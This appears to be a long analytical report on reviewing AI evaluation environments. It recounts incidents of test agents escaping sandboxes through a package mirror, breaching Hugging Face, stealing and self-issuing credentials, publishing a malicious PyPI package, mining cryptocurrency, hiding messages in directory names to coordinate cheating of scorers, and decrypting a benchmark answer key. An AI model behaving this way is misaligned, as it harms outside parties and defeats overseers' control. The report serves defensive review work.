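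The mirror could store files as well as fetch them. An agent wrote a file to it on 20 April, the earliest case OpenAI has found. By mid-May, agents were leaving notes there for one another. They didn't need a security flaw to do this because OpenAI had given them all the same login. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some forbidden internet access at about the same time.

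A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the mirror. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the mirror to move through the network. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

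The agents controlled the mirror for more than a week. They used it so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July, and the outage led responders to discover the next day that someone had taken it over. OpenAI took the mirror offline and rebuilt it. The company removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

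The first three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed, but at 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent opened a public bug-tracking page. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but its agents found another within about a day of the tests restarting.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine underneath its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the direct connection, but they didn't apply to the package mirror's own traffic, so the agent reached the internet through the mirror.

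The agents suspected that Hugging Face might host solutions to their test. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that, from the agent's point of view, the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also used the mirror to bring a private 731-megabyte file back into OpenAI's platform, so the mirror carried large amounts of data in as well as requests out.

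Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, using AI-based monitoring among other means. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, after an analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had found no tampering with public models and verified that its published packages were clean. A poisoned package could have spread the attack to the many developers who install Hugging Face's software.

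Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own cloud systems prompted an investigation. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

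A specialist reviewer who only checked the mirror for known flaws might well have approved it, since the agents used flaws that nobody had reported. Willison points out that the release notes for JFrog's repaired version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. A more useful check would have been to assume that an agent had taken over the mirror and ask what it could reach from there. That would have shown, without anyone having to discover a new flaw, that the agent could reach the public internet.

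### Publishing a package

Registries allow uploads as well as downloads, so a review form should list publishing packages as a separate capability from installing them. Installing a malicious package puts the test machine at risk, while publishing one also exposes anyone who later installs it.

Anthropic's PyPI incident began with a capture-the-flag task whose prompt wrongly stated that Claude Mythos 5 had no internet access. In the documents of the task's fictional company, the model found setup instructions telling new developers to install a Python package whose name nobody had registered. The model expected that if it published a package under that name, the company's simulated staff would install it and run its code. Anthropic isn't sure whether the task's designers intended this solution, but thinks it plausible that they did.

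The model chose this plan within its first 70 actions, then took more than 1,300 further actions to carry it out. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and to find cryptocurrency to pay for a number. Eventually it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package.

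PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By September, Anthropic believed that all 15 real systems that had run it, including the one that leaked credentials, belonged to security vendors that routinely install new packages to check for malware. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

As far as Anthropic knows, no ordinary developer ran the code. PyPI's quick removal of the package helped. The name probably helped too, since few people outside the test had any reason to install a package that only a fictional company used. Many more people might have installed it in the same hour if its name had been close to that of a popular package.

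A frozen copy would have prevented the upload, and so would an on-demand mirror, unless the model had found a way through it. Even a direct connection limited to PyPI would probably have prevented it, because the model had to go outside PyPI to get its email address. A team that wants to test this kind of attack can run a private registry inside the practice network and have simulated employees install packages from it. The agent can then publish any package there, and the team can score the result without involving outsiders.

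### Package names that models invent

A model can also install something harmful by mistake. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist but have plausible names. An attacker who notices such a name can register it and upload malicious code for anyone who follows the model's advice to install. Nesbitt traces the term for this, "slopsquatting", to a conversation with Seth Larson in April 2025.

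Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the packages the models recommended against lists from PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7 percent were for packages that didn't exist, and these included 205,474 different names. Commercial models invented 5.2 percent of the packages they recommended, and open-source models invented 21.7 percent.

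Many of the invented package names recurred, which makes them more useful to an attacker. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In those runs, 43 percent of the names appeared every time and 39 percent never appeared again. Lowering the randomness of a model's answers reduced the rate of invented names but did not eliminate them.

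These rates don't directly measure installations. Only 7 percent of the outputs contained an install command, so Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model which packages its code or the task would require. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024.

Churilov repeated the experiment with the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned, about the same as the commercial models in the earlier study. But the one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the others. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. Registry rules prevent outsiders from registering some of these names.

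Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that they invented 24.7 percent of the Python packages they named. Giving the models relevant reference material cut the rate to 11.5 percent.

Attackers have taken few of the invented names so far. Churilov checked 2,282 of them against the live registries and found that someone had registered 25, or about 1 percent, within roughly six months. At least one contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using them. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had since removed.

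As a rough illustration, suppose the agents in a large test programme try to install 100,000 packages, and 4 percent of the names, or 4,000, are invented. If somebody has registered 1 percent of those invented names, the agents will install about 40 packages from unknown people, and perhaps one or two will be malicious. The true figure could be higher if attackers choose the names that models repeat most often. It could be lower for agents that can search the registry before installing anything, which neither study tested.

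Checking that a package exists doesn't solve the problem. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the package names invented by small local models already exist on PyPI, as lookalikes or as low-quality packages that merely occupy the name. An on-demand mirror would fetch these like any other package. A frozen copy would provide them only if it already contained them.

An age limit would help more. If a mirror refused every package less than a week old, it would never have delivered the one Claude published, because PyPI removed that package within about an hour. The same delay is sensible when a team fills a frozen copy, which may otherwise preserve a malicious package long after the public registry has deleted it.

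Invented package names alone seem a fairly weak reason for specialist review. Malicious code installed under such a name would run inside a sandbox that should already be able to contain hostile code, and it would have nothing to steal if the team had kept credentials out.

### Whether a mirror is still worth having

OpenAI removed the mirror from its research platform, which is strong evidence that the company no longer trusted the mirror to contain its agents. The removal doesn't show that a direct connection to the registries would have been safer.

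A comparison with Anthropic's incidents suggests that a mirror makes it harder for agents to get out. Anthropic's models had an open internet connection, and Anthropic reports that they got into other companies' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI's agents first had to find a previously unknown flaw, and OpenAI says they used a substantial amount of computation to get out. A weaker model might not have managed it. A mirror also gives the security team one place to record requests, block suspicious packages and cut off every agent at once.

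But a single flaw in a central server can affect every test that uses it. On 9 July, agents replaced a trusted software image in the mirror's store with one they controlled. Any test that requested the trusted image could have received the replacement. OpenAI found no evidence that any test had run it. Still, a team could easily mistake the effects of such a swap for a model's own behaviour.

The protection also failed more than once. Agents reached the internet through the mirror in May, took it over in June, and got out through the rebuilt version in July. Software that stores, converts and fetches packages for several programming languages is complicated, and the next product may also have undiscovered flaws. OpenAI now says any service its high-risk tests can still reach must be isolated, restricted or replaced so that it can't be used to bypass the other controls.

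A mirror is therefore a reasonable safeguard for a coding test with a released model and its usual protections, where the main concern is accidental contact with systems outside the sandbox. In a test that rewards an unreleased model with reduced safeguards for finding security flaws, the mirror is another system the model could attack, and it is connected to the internet. Under Anthropic's August rule for its partners, the sandbox in such tests may connect only to the model, so it cannot use an on-demand mirror.

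Most coding tasks need a predictable set of packages, so a team can usually test agents without a live mirror. It can often identify any missing packages from agents' requests in earlier runs. Removing the live mirror mainly limits tests of whether an agent can find and choose unfamiliar software. A large frozen copy of the package repository preserves much of that choice, but not the newest releases.

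### What to ask about each arrangement

The table gives the questions that seem most likely to expose a hidden connection or a harmful package.

| Arrangement | Outside connection during the test | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Built in beforehand | None | Where did the team build the sandbox, and which credentials were on that machine? Did it fix the package versions? |
| Frozen local copy | None, if the server is cut off too | Can the server itself reach the internet? Can an agent write to it? How old were the packages when the team copied them? |
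| On-demand mirror | Through the mirror | What could an agent reach if it controlled the mirror? Which tests share it, and do they share a login? |
| Public registry | Direct | Can the agent upload as well as download? Which other sites can it reach? |

Teams can easily overlook the machine that builds the sandbox. When they install packages beforehand, any malicious code in the packages runs during preparation, possibly on a researcher's own computer, where it could steal passwords even if the finished sandbox is completely sealed. Building the sandbox on a temporary machine without credentials avoids this.

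Built-in packages and a properly isolated frozen copy can count as a closed network, and using either shouldn't be a reason for specialist review. An on-demand mirror should count as an internet connection, even if the sandbox can contact nothing else. Specialists should review it before its first use, after any major change, and before a much stronger model uses it. A direct connection to a public registry needs review for each new test design, because the reviewer has to check whether the task gives the agent a reason to publish something.

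The reviewer can check a mirror's isolation, without looking for new flaws, by trying to open an unrelated website from the server that runs it. If the page loads, an agent that takes over the mirror will have the same access, and the firewall around the sandbox won't stop it. The team can then restrict the mirror's outbound traffic to the registries it needs, or disconnect it and use only the packages already stored there.

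## Cloud access: what an agent's credentials can reach

A sandbox with no browser or package mirror may still connect to the team's cloud account, often because the team stores its test data there. An agent usually has to guess a password or find a flaw to get into another company's systems, but it may have permission to use its own team's account from the start. With a valid key, it can delete a database or rent a hundred machines.

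Better isolation doesn't solve this problem. *Airlock* (2026) describes a sandbox that checks an agent's network and file operations against the user's policy, even if the agent has taken over its virtual machine's kernel. Its guarantees don't cover the misuse of authorised remote services. If the policy lets an agent use a storage service, what the agent can do to the files there depends mostly on its key's permissions.

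### How an agent gets cloud access that nobody meant to give it

Every request to a cloud service, such as to read a file or start a machine, comes from an identity belonging to a person, a program or a machine. The service checks what that identity may do and accepts or refuses the request. Administrators often group permissions into roles, which approved identities can take on when needed. A program that takes on a role receives a temporary credential called a token.

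A rented machine can have a role too. Programs on the machine then need no stored password, because they can request a token from the metadata service at a fixed internal address. An agent with a shell can often get the same token. If an administrator once gave the machine a role that allows deleting old backups, the agent may be able to delete them, even if its test plan lists no cloud tools.

Running the agent in a virtual machine doesn't necessarily remove this access. *Sandboxed to Compromised*, by the cloud security vendor Sonrai Security, reports ways to extract role credentials from Amazon's hosted code interpreters, which run in small virtual machines that can have their own metadata service.

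Ambient authority means the permissions that come with an agent's environment. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent as a combination of a model, its tools, the environment where they run, and the authority available there. The risk comes from any authority beyond what the task needs. A review form that covers only the model and its tools would miss this risk.

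Some of that authority is indirect. An agent may have permission only to start an automated build, the process that tests and releases new software. But the build may run with production credentials, which the agent can use if it can also edit the build's script. Goel also describes a company-wide agent with its own broad identity, which employees can use to get files they couldn't open themselves. An evaluation platform could have the same weakness if every researcher's agent used one shared identity.

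Goel, who works at Microsoft, tested how readily an agent exposes credentials left in its environment. The agent used GPT-5.1 and could read and write files, run shell commands, send web requests and start a build. In one scenario, the credentials were in environment variables, settings that programs inherit when they start. Credentials appeared in the agent's output, logs or network requests in all ten runs. After Goel removed them from the environment, none leaked in ten more runs, and the agent still completed its task every time.

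Ten runs are normally too few to rule out a serious risk, but this result is convincing because an agent can't leak a secret that isn't there. In another scenario, Goel filtered out malicious instructions planted in files, which cut unsafe behaviour only from 90 to 50 percent.

Goel assumes that the agent means well but makes mistakes, and that the cloud infrastructure works as designed. Neither assumption is safe when an evaluator rewards an unreleased model for finding security flaws.

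### The same agent with two different credentials

Suppose an agent has to summarise the logs of 200 past experiments, stored in a cloud folder. One researcher gives it a key that can read this folder and expires after an hour. Another uses the same model, tools and task, but runs the agent on an old machine whose role can create other roles, choose their permissions and assume them.

| | One-hour key to one folder | Role that can create other roles |
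|---|---|---|
| Read | The logs in that folder | Potentially everything stored in the account |
| Change | Nothing | Files, databases, machines and other users' permissions |
| Spend | Small charges for downloads | The cost of as many machines as the account's limits allow |
| Expose | The logs, if the agent has somewhere to send them | Any stored data, and internal services that the agent opens to the internet |
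| After the credential expires | Any copies of the logs remain | The new roles remain, and someone may still be able to use them |

A role that lets an agent create and take on other roles can look harmless, because it may not include permission to read any files. The agent could still create a role that can read everything, then take it on. Administrators can prevent this by limiting the permissions of any new role. A reviewer has to check for that limit, since the original role's listed permissions won't necessarily show what access an agent can gain.

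If the agent started 50 machines with graphics processors at $30 an hour each, running them overnight for twelve hours would cost $18,000.

The first key expires after an hour, but an agent copying 100 megabytes a second could copy 360 gigabytes in that time. The time limit mainly helps if somebody finds the key in a log a week later. During the test, most of the protection comes from restricting the key to read-only access to one folder.

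### The ROME case

An agent can also waste a team's computing budget even without a cloud key. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a model built to carry out long tasks with software tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including probes of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the alerts coincided with the agent's tool calls. Without being instructed to do either, the agent had diverted graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining and opened a reverse tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address. A reverse tunnel is an outgoing connection that lets someone outside reach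 back in.

ROME is good evidence for restricting outgoing connections and watching for unexplained computing use, but weak evidence about cloud permissions. Goel, relying on an SC Media article, cites it as an enterprise agent that became an insider threat through inherited credentials. *Let It Flow* doesn't support that description, because the agent was in training and the paper mentions no inherited credentials. The agent already had access to the processors and a way to make outgoing connections.

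### What agents reached at OpenAI on 19 July

Cloud permissions mattered much more at OpenAI than in the Hugging Face intrusion, which had ended six days earlier. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over a cluster (a group of machines managed as one system) in its managed cloud service. They also obtained tokens for three other systems: one stores the company's secrets, one controls cloud identities and permissions, and one automatically builds and tests software.

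With these credentials, the agents created public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud. A load balancer distributes incoming traffic among the machines behind it, so creating public ones potentially exposed part of the internal research platform to the internet. An agent with permission to create public entry points can therefore weaken a network boundary from the inside without sending any data out.

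OpenAI says the wider incident did not affect customer data, and that this activity played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. Its security team still had to rebuild the cluster and its database and storage. The company also blocked the research platform from creating internet-facing load balancers.

On the same day, in a separate run, agents from another internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package mirror's storage. They used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials for the mirror. Setting credentials to expire offers little protection when an agent can issue itself new ones.

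Monitoring caught the activity on 19 July because the package mirror's roles were making unusual identity-related requests. This suggests that narrow roles also make suspicious activity easier to detect, because a request to change permissions stands out when it comes from a role that normally does only one job, but might look routine from an administrator's account.

Outsiders have checked this part of the incident less thoroughly than the rest. METR (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, but focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at that period. The account of 19 July therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own report, though the company had little reason to exaggerate what its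 agents reached.

### What an ordinary researcher's access can lead to

Agents at OpenAI had spent weeks attacking the research platform. Evaluators more typically worry about what an agent could do with an ordinary researcher's access. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published on 7 July 2026, describes a two-week exercise that tested this on a staging copy of the institute's research platform.

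AISI used several advanced models in three ways. A coding agent reviewed the platform's source code, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher worked with a model interactively and approved each action.

Both methods that attacked the live system found the same serious flaw. An ordinary user could combine five steps to gain extra permissions and then reach other users' work and data, without those users clicking on anything. The flaw also affected the real platform, and AISI has since fixed it. One model found this attack for less than £150 in usage charges.

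The institute's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought routine review would probably have missed it. This weakens the case for a specialist review that consists only of reading configuration files. The source-code review produced the most reports of serious problems, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. It was the easiest method to set up, but it took the most human time because experienced engineers spent so long sorting through the reports.

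A basic commercial alert system didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. AISI's more advanced monitoring detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. An organisation that relied on the basic system might not have known if an agent was reading other researchers' data.

### What an agent can learn without extra permissions

An agent can also learn a lot about its operator from a sandbox with almost no outside access. In a study published in April 2026, *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI placed the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and told it to find out how and why it was there. At first, the agent could contact only internal proxies that relayed its requests to language models.

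Besides identifying AISI, the agent inferred an employee's full name from a username in the network settings. It identified the cloud provider from hardware identifiers and version strings, and learned from configuration files how the internal proxy authenticated requests. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand customised models, which the agent used to work out an accurate timeline of AISI's research.

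AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. Many sandboxes share part of this problem. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of five products, notes that Amazon and Google label their cloud machines with identifiable product names, which code inside a sandbox may be able to read.

None of this information gave the agent new permissions, and AISI had explicitly asked it to look. The employee's name and the proxy's login method could still help an attacker. The list of models is a more direct warning about cloud access, because the team presumably wanted the agent to use a language model, not to see a catalogue of the institute's work. Permission to use one item in a service often includes permission to list all the others, and a team may not notice this when it grants access.

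The agent also concluded that it was in a test. AISI doubts that removing every identifying detail would prevent this, since an unusually empty environment is itself a clue.

### Whether a narrow credential makes review unnecessary

A team could create a separate cloud account for one test, put only the test's data in it, and give the agent a short-lived key that lets it read one folder. The team could then reasonably argue that a specialist would have nothing to review.

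There is some evidence that limits like these work. During the intrusion at Hugging Face, an agent took temporary credentials from one of the company's production servers. The credentials let it read information about that server and the work running there, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. In Goel's experiment, removing unneeded credentials stopped the leaks, and the agent could still do its task. AISI ran its exercise in a separate environment that held no real data, so a successful attack there harmed nobody.

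One argument for having specialists review all cloud access is that the team may be wrong about how narrow the access is. The machine's role may permit many actions that the key does not. In the Hugging Face intrusion, another agent used a server's credential to read a single secret, which belonged to the company's access-management tool and led to administrator-level read access to a cluster.

A separate account may not fully isolate an agent either. Companies often group their cloud accounts under one organisation, with central administrators who can manage them all. SecurityBrief, a trade publication, notes in its report on an attack demonstration by the vendor Skyhawk Security that an intruder who controls such an organisation can reach accounts across it. This matters only if an agent can get that central access, so the test account should hold no credentials for managing the organisation.

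These cases show that an organisation can misjudge what its existing permissions allow, even if it employs security experts. A team that certifies its own key as narrow could easily make the same mistake. However, the cases don't show a narrow key in an otherwise empty account leading to serious harm. The agents at OpenAI were on a large shared platform, and AISI's attacker started with a researcher's shell access.

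It therefore seems best for specialists to review the account set-up once and let teams reuse it. They would confirm that the machine passes no role to the agent, that the account holds nothing else of value, and that the key grants only the access described. Tests that use this set-up unchanged, with a read-only key to data whose leak the team could tolerate, could go ahead without a separate review.

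A test should get its own review if the agent's credentials can do any of the following:

- create identities or change permissions
- read stored secrets
- start machines or automated builds
- open a service to the internet
- reach an account that other people use

The review should include an attack that starts with the machine and credentials the agent will have. AISI spent less than £1,000 on model usage for its whole exercise, so even a small evaluator could probably afford a modest version, though it would also need engineers who can judge the findings. AISI plans to repeat the exercise as models change, and an approved account set-up needs retesting for the same reason.

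## Several agents at once: when separate runs affect each other

Once specialists have approved a cloud account or a sandbox, dozens of tests may use it on the same night. Agents that can write to the same place can pass data to one another, but each test's form covers only one agent, one key and one folder. A test can look harmless on its form because the form doesn't show what the other agents can reach.

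### Three arrangements that people call multi-agent

The term covers set-ups that raise different questions for a reviewer.

- In a designed team, somebody chooses the agents, gives each a role and decides how they communicate. One agent might divide up a software project while eight others write the code.
- An agent with helpers starts alone and launches sub-agents for parts of its task. The model decides during the run how many to start and what to tell them.
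- Separate runs each have their own task and sandbox, and the evaluator expects no contact between them. They may still use the same package mirror, storage or login.

For agents designed as a team, the reviewer can ask for a diagram of which agents can contact which others. Helpers are less predictable, so it matters more whether they inherit the first agent's credentials, whether one spending limit covers them all, and whether they stop when the first agent stops. Separate runs that affect each other are the easiest to miss, because each test plan will correctly describe a single agent.

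### Access that two agents hold jointly

Suppose a platform runs two agents for different teams. An analyst agent summarises confidential interview notes and has no internet connection. A research agent reads public web pages and has no access to the notes. Both can read and write the same scratch folder, because the platform gives every run the same temporary storage.

The research agent opens a page where an attacker has hidden a request for the interview notes, and saves the page's text to the scratch folder. The analyst agent reads the file, mistakes the request for part of its job and copies the notes into the folder. The research agent then sends the notes to the attacker's site in a web request.

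| | Can read the notes | Reads untrusted pages | Can send data outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst agent alone | Yes | No | No |
| Research agent alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both, with the scratch folder | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each agent satisfies Meta's Rule of Two on its own, but together they have all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta. The leak could happen without an attacker if the analyst agent saves a draft in the folder and the research agent pastes a sentence from it into a search box.

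The platform's owner could fix this by letting the analyst agent read the folder but not write to it. A malicious page could still mislead the analyst, but its notes could not get back to the research agent.

Checking every pair of runs soon becomes impractical, since 40 runs make 780 pairs. It is easier to examine the shared folder once and assume that every agent with access can read whatever any one agent can write there.

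The problem is more general than leaks. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members. Anderson's clearest example is a hacking group that used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents. Anthropic's monitoring didn't recognise the campaign from its parts.

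### The message board at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the package mirror played the same role as the scratch folder. On 12 May 2026, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note on the mirror asking for it. The next day, other agents exploring the mirror found notes like this and began adding their own.

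The early notes asked for files and information. When agents reached the internet on 26 May, they relied partly on what they had read in the notes. By early July, they were also exchanging commands, results and credentials. OpenAI calls the collection of notes an "emergent" message board because nobody had designed it.

OpenAI removed the shared login when it rebuilt the mirror, but on 8 July agents started a new message board there by writing messages in directory names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the agents needed only the permissions for installing packages to do this. The mirror also let agents see what others had recently fetched, which is how some of them realised that other agents were running. Separate logins and install-only permissions therefore don't guarantee that runs are separate.

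By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. They shared partial solutions, tools and requests for help, but most of the later posts were about ways to cheat the test's automatic scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to try something that might help the rest.

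METR concluded that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a long run. METR was less sure how much the coordination helped overall, because the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period it examined.

Agents also used the board to share access between runs. The agent that found the Hugging Face credentials posted them there for everyone before the intrusion. Agents using two different models took part in the intrusion, and one running GPT-5.6 Sol read protected data with a credential from the board. Rating each run by its own model would have underestimated what that agent could do, because it could use whatever agents on the other model had discovered.

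Some agents were more likely to join the board than others. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed there. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Anderson points out that an agent probably wouldn't have found the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Removing impossible tasks might have kept many agents away, but OpenAI says it is hard to ensure that every problem in a large training run is solvable as intended.

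### What one agent left for later runs

The agents in the AI Security Institute's July incident could communicate through a public website because they had open internet access, even though they had no comparable internal service to write to.

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and other material. According to the AI Security Institute, later agents found and used these. The institute then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left.

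The accounts and messages were on somebody else's servers, so deleting each virtual machine at the end of its run wouldn't have removed them. A later agent could start with a clean sandbox and still inherit an account it hadn't created.

The institute counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, but these may not reflect independent decisions, because an agent that finds a ready-made account has less to do before it acts without permission. The count is therefore an unreliable basis for estimating how often a model would behave this way on its own.

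### Why a team can act less safely than one agent

Sharing that the designer intended can also go wrong. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In their main experiments, a manager agent divided a programming project among eight coding agents, and all nine shared one workspace.

One project was a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents couldn't meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it sent everyone else home at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

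The team and the single agent therefore faced the same trade-off, and the researchers measured which goal each favoured. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The models ranked differently on a second project, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A small gap on one task evidently isn't enough to approve a model for teamwork on another.

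Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for somebody else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis project. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points. For the news recommender, however, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the difference only for Opus 4.7.

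They then tried several remedies:

| Change to the team | Effect on the two programming projects |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work | No reliable improvement, even when told to look for safety problems |
| Shared group chat | Some improvement on the sepsis project with the stronger models, but not reliable |
| Manager writes a safety document | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One agent becomes safety lead | Often effective, but uneven across models |
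| Safety document and safety lead together | Most reliable, usually close to the single agent's results |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and had explicit permission to fix any part of it. All the coding agents could already edit files in the shared workspace, so the lead mainly gained authority. Two teams with the same tools behaved very differently, so a team's access alone is not enough to judge it by.

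The study covers only Claude models, and its projects forced a choice between two goals, which many tasks don't. It also didn't test whether teams are more likely than single agents to attack a sandbox or misuse a credential. Its main lesson for a platform reviewer is that good behaviour by a single agent is weak evidence that a team of the same agents will behave well. An evaluator who justified a lighter review by a single agent's good behaviour should reconsider that decision before adding more agents.

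### Helpers and unintended answers

Evidence about agents that start sub-agents is more limited. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that in two multi-agent BrowseComp tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. In one, after hundreds of failed searches, it sent sub-agents to look for the benchmark and its encryption method.

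According to The Decoder, the rate of such cases was 0.87 percent in the multi-agent set-up and 0.24 percent with a single agent. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives the underlying counts as 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent run and 3 in the best single-agent run. These counts include unintended solutions of all kinds, so the 0.87 percent rate is not the share of tasks in which the model decrypted the answers.

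The counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. If both set-ups were equally prone to unintended solutions, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would still occur about 6 percent of the time. The single-agent count may also be incomplete, because Anthropic describes those three cases as additional ones that its earlier check had missed, and that check may already have caught others. The difference could also arise because a group of helpers searches more pages and so has more chances to come across a leaked answer.

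Anthropic didn't treat the behaviour as an alignment failure, since it hadn't restricted how the model could search. When it removed the leaks and repeated the 11 multi-agent problems, the model still got 8 right. The finding gives a benchmark's designer a good reason to check whether its answers are online, but it adds little to the case for a platform review beyond what the agents' web access already requires.

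### When agents don't know about each other

An evaluator might respond to the message board by trying to block all communication between agents. Agents that share a machine can also cause problems when they can't easily recognise one another.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine. Each had to translate the same program, which ran on a fourth machine, into a different programming language. None initially knew that the others existed.

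The agents quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Some later recognised that they had conflicting instructions, left apologies in shared files and agreed to stop. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

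Each agent had an ordinary task and its own virtual machine, so three individual reviews might have approved them all. A reviewer who started from the fourth machine would have seen that the three agents could lock one another out.

Identical agents can also overload a service without conflicting with each other. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managing jobs on a system with limited capacity all checked it so often that one run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Copies of a model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so behavior that is harmless in one run may bring down a service that hundreds of runs share.

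Removing direct communication channels may not stop agents from coordinating if they have a reason to cooperate. In a simulated market, Anthropic's agents kept matching prices to the penny after they could no longer message one another, because they could all see a public list of prices.

### Whether "multi-agent" should be the trigger

OpenAI does not consider communication between agents inherently a problem. It trains its most advanced models to divide work among a few sub-agents, which exchange information through a collaboration tool that the company provides. The problem at the package mirror was that agents on unrelated tasks had improvised their own channel.

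OpenAI benefits commercially from models that work well together, but the distinction is reasonable. The turf wars show that agents can do damage when they don't communicate, and people can more easily follow agents that communicate openly through a known channel than agents that hide notes in directory names.

Training agents to use an approved collaboration tool may also encourage unauthorised communication. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found rare cases where agents had improvised channels even though the tool was off. It believes they had generalised from training with the tool. In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July activity, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with agents that weren't supposed to have it, rose sharply. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a model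 was trained with a collaboration tool, even if the test uses only one agent at a time.

Using the number of agents as the trigger for review would send a lot of harmless work to specialists, although teams could easily report the number. For example, nine agents writing a program in one sealed sandbox, with no credentials or outside connection, pose little more danger to the platform than one agent would. The trigger would also have missed the incidents at OpenAI and the AI Security Institute if each evaluator had filled in a form for a single run.

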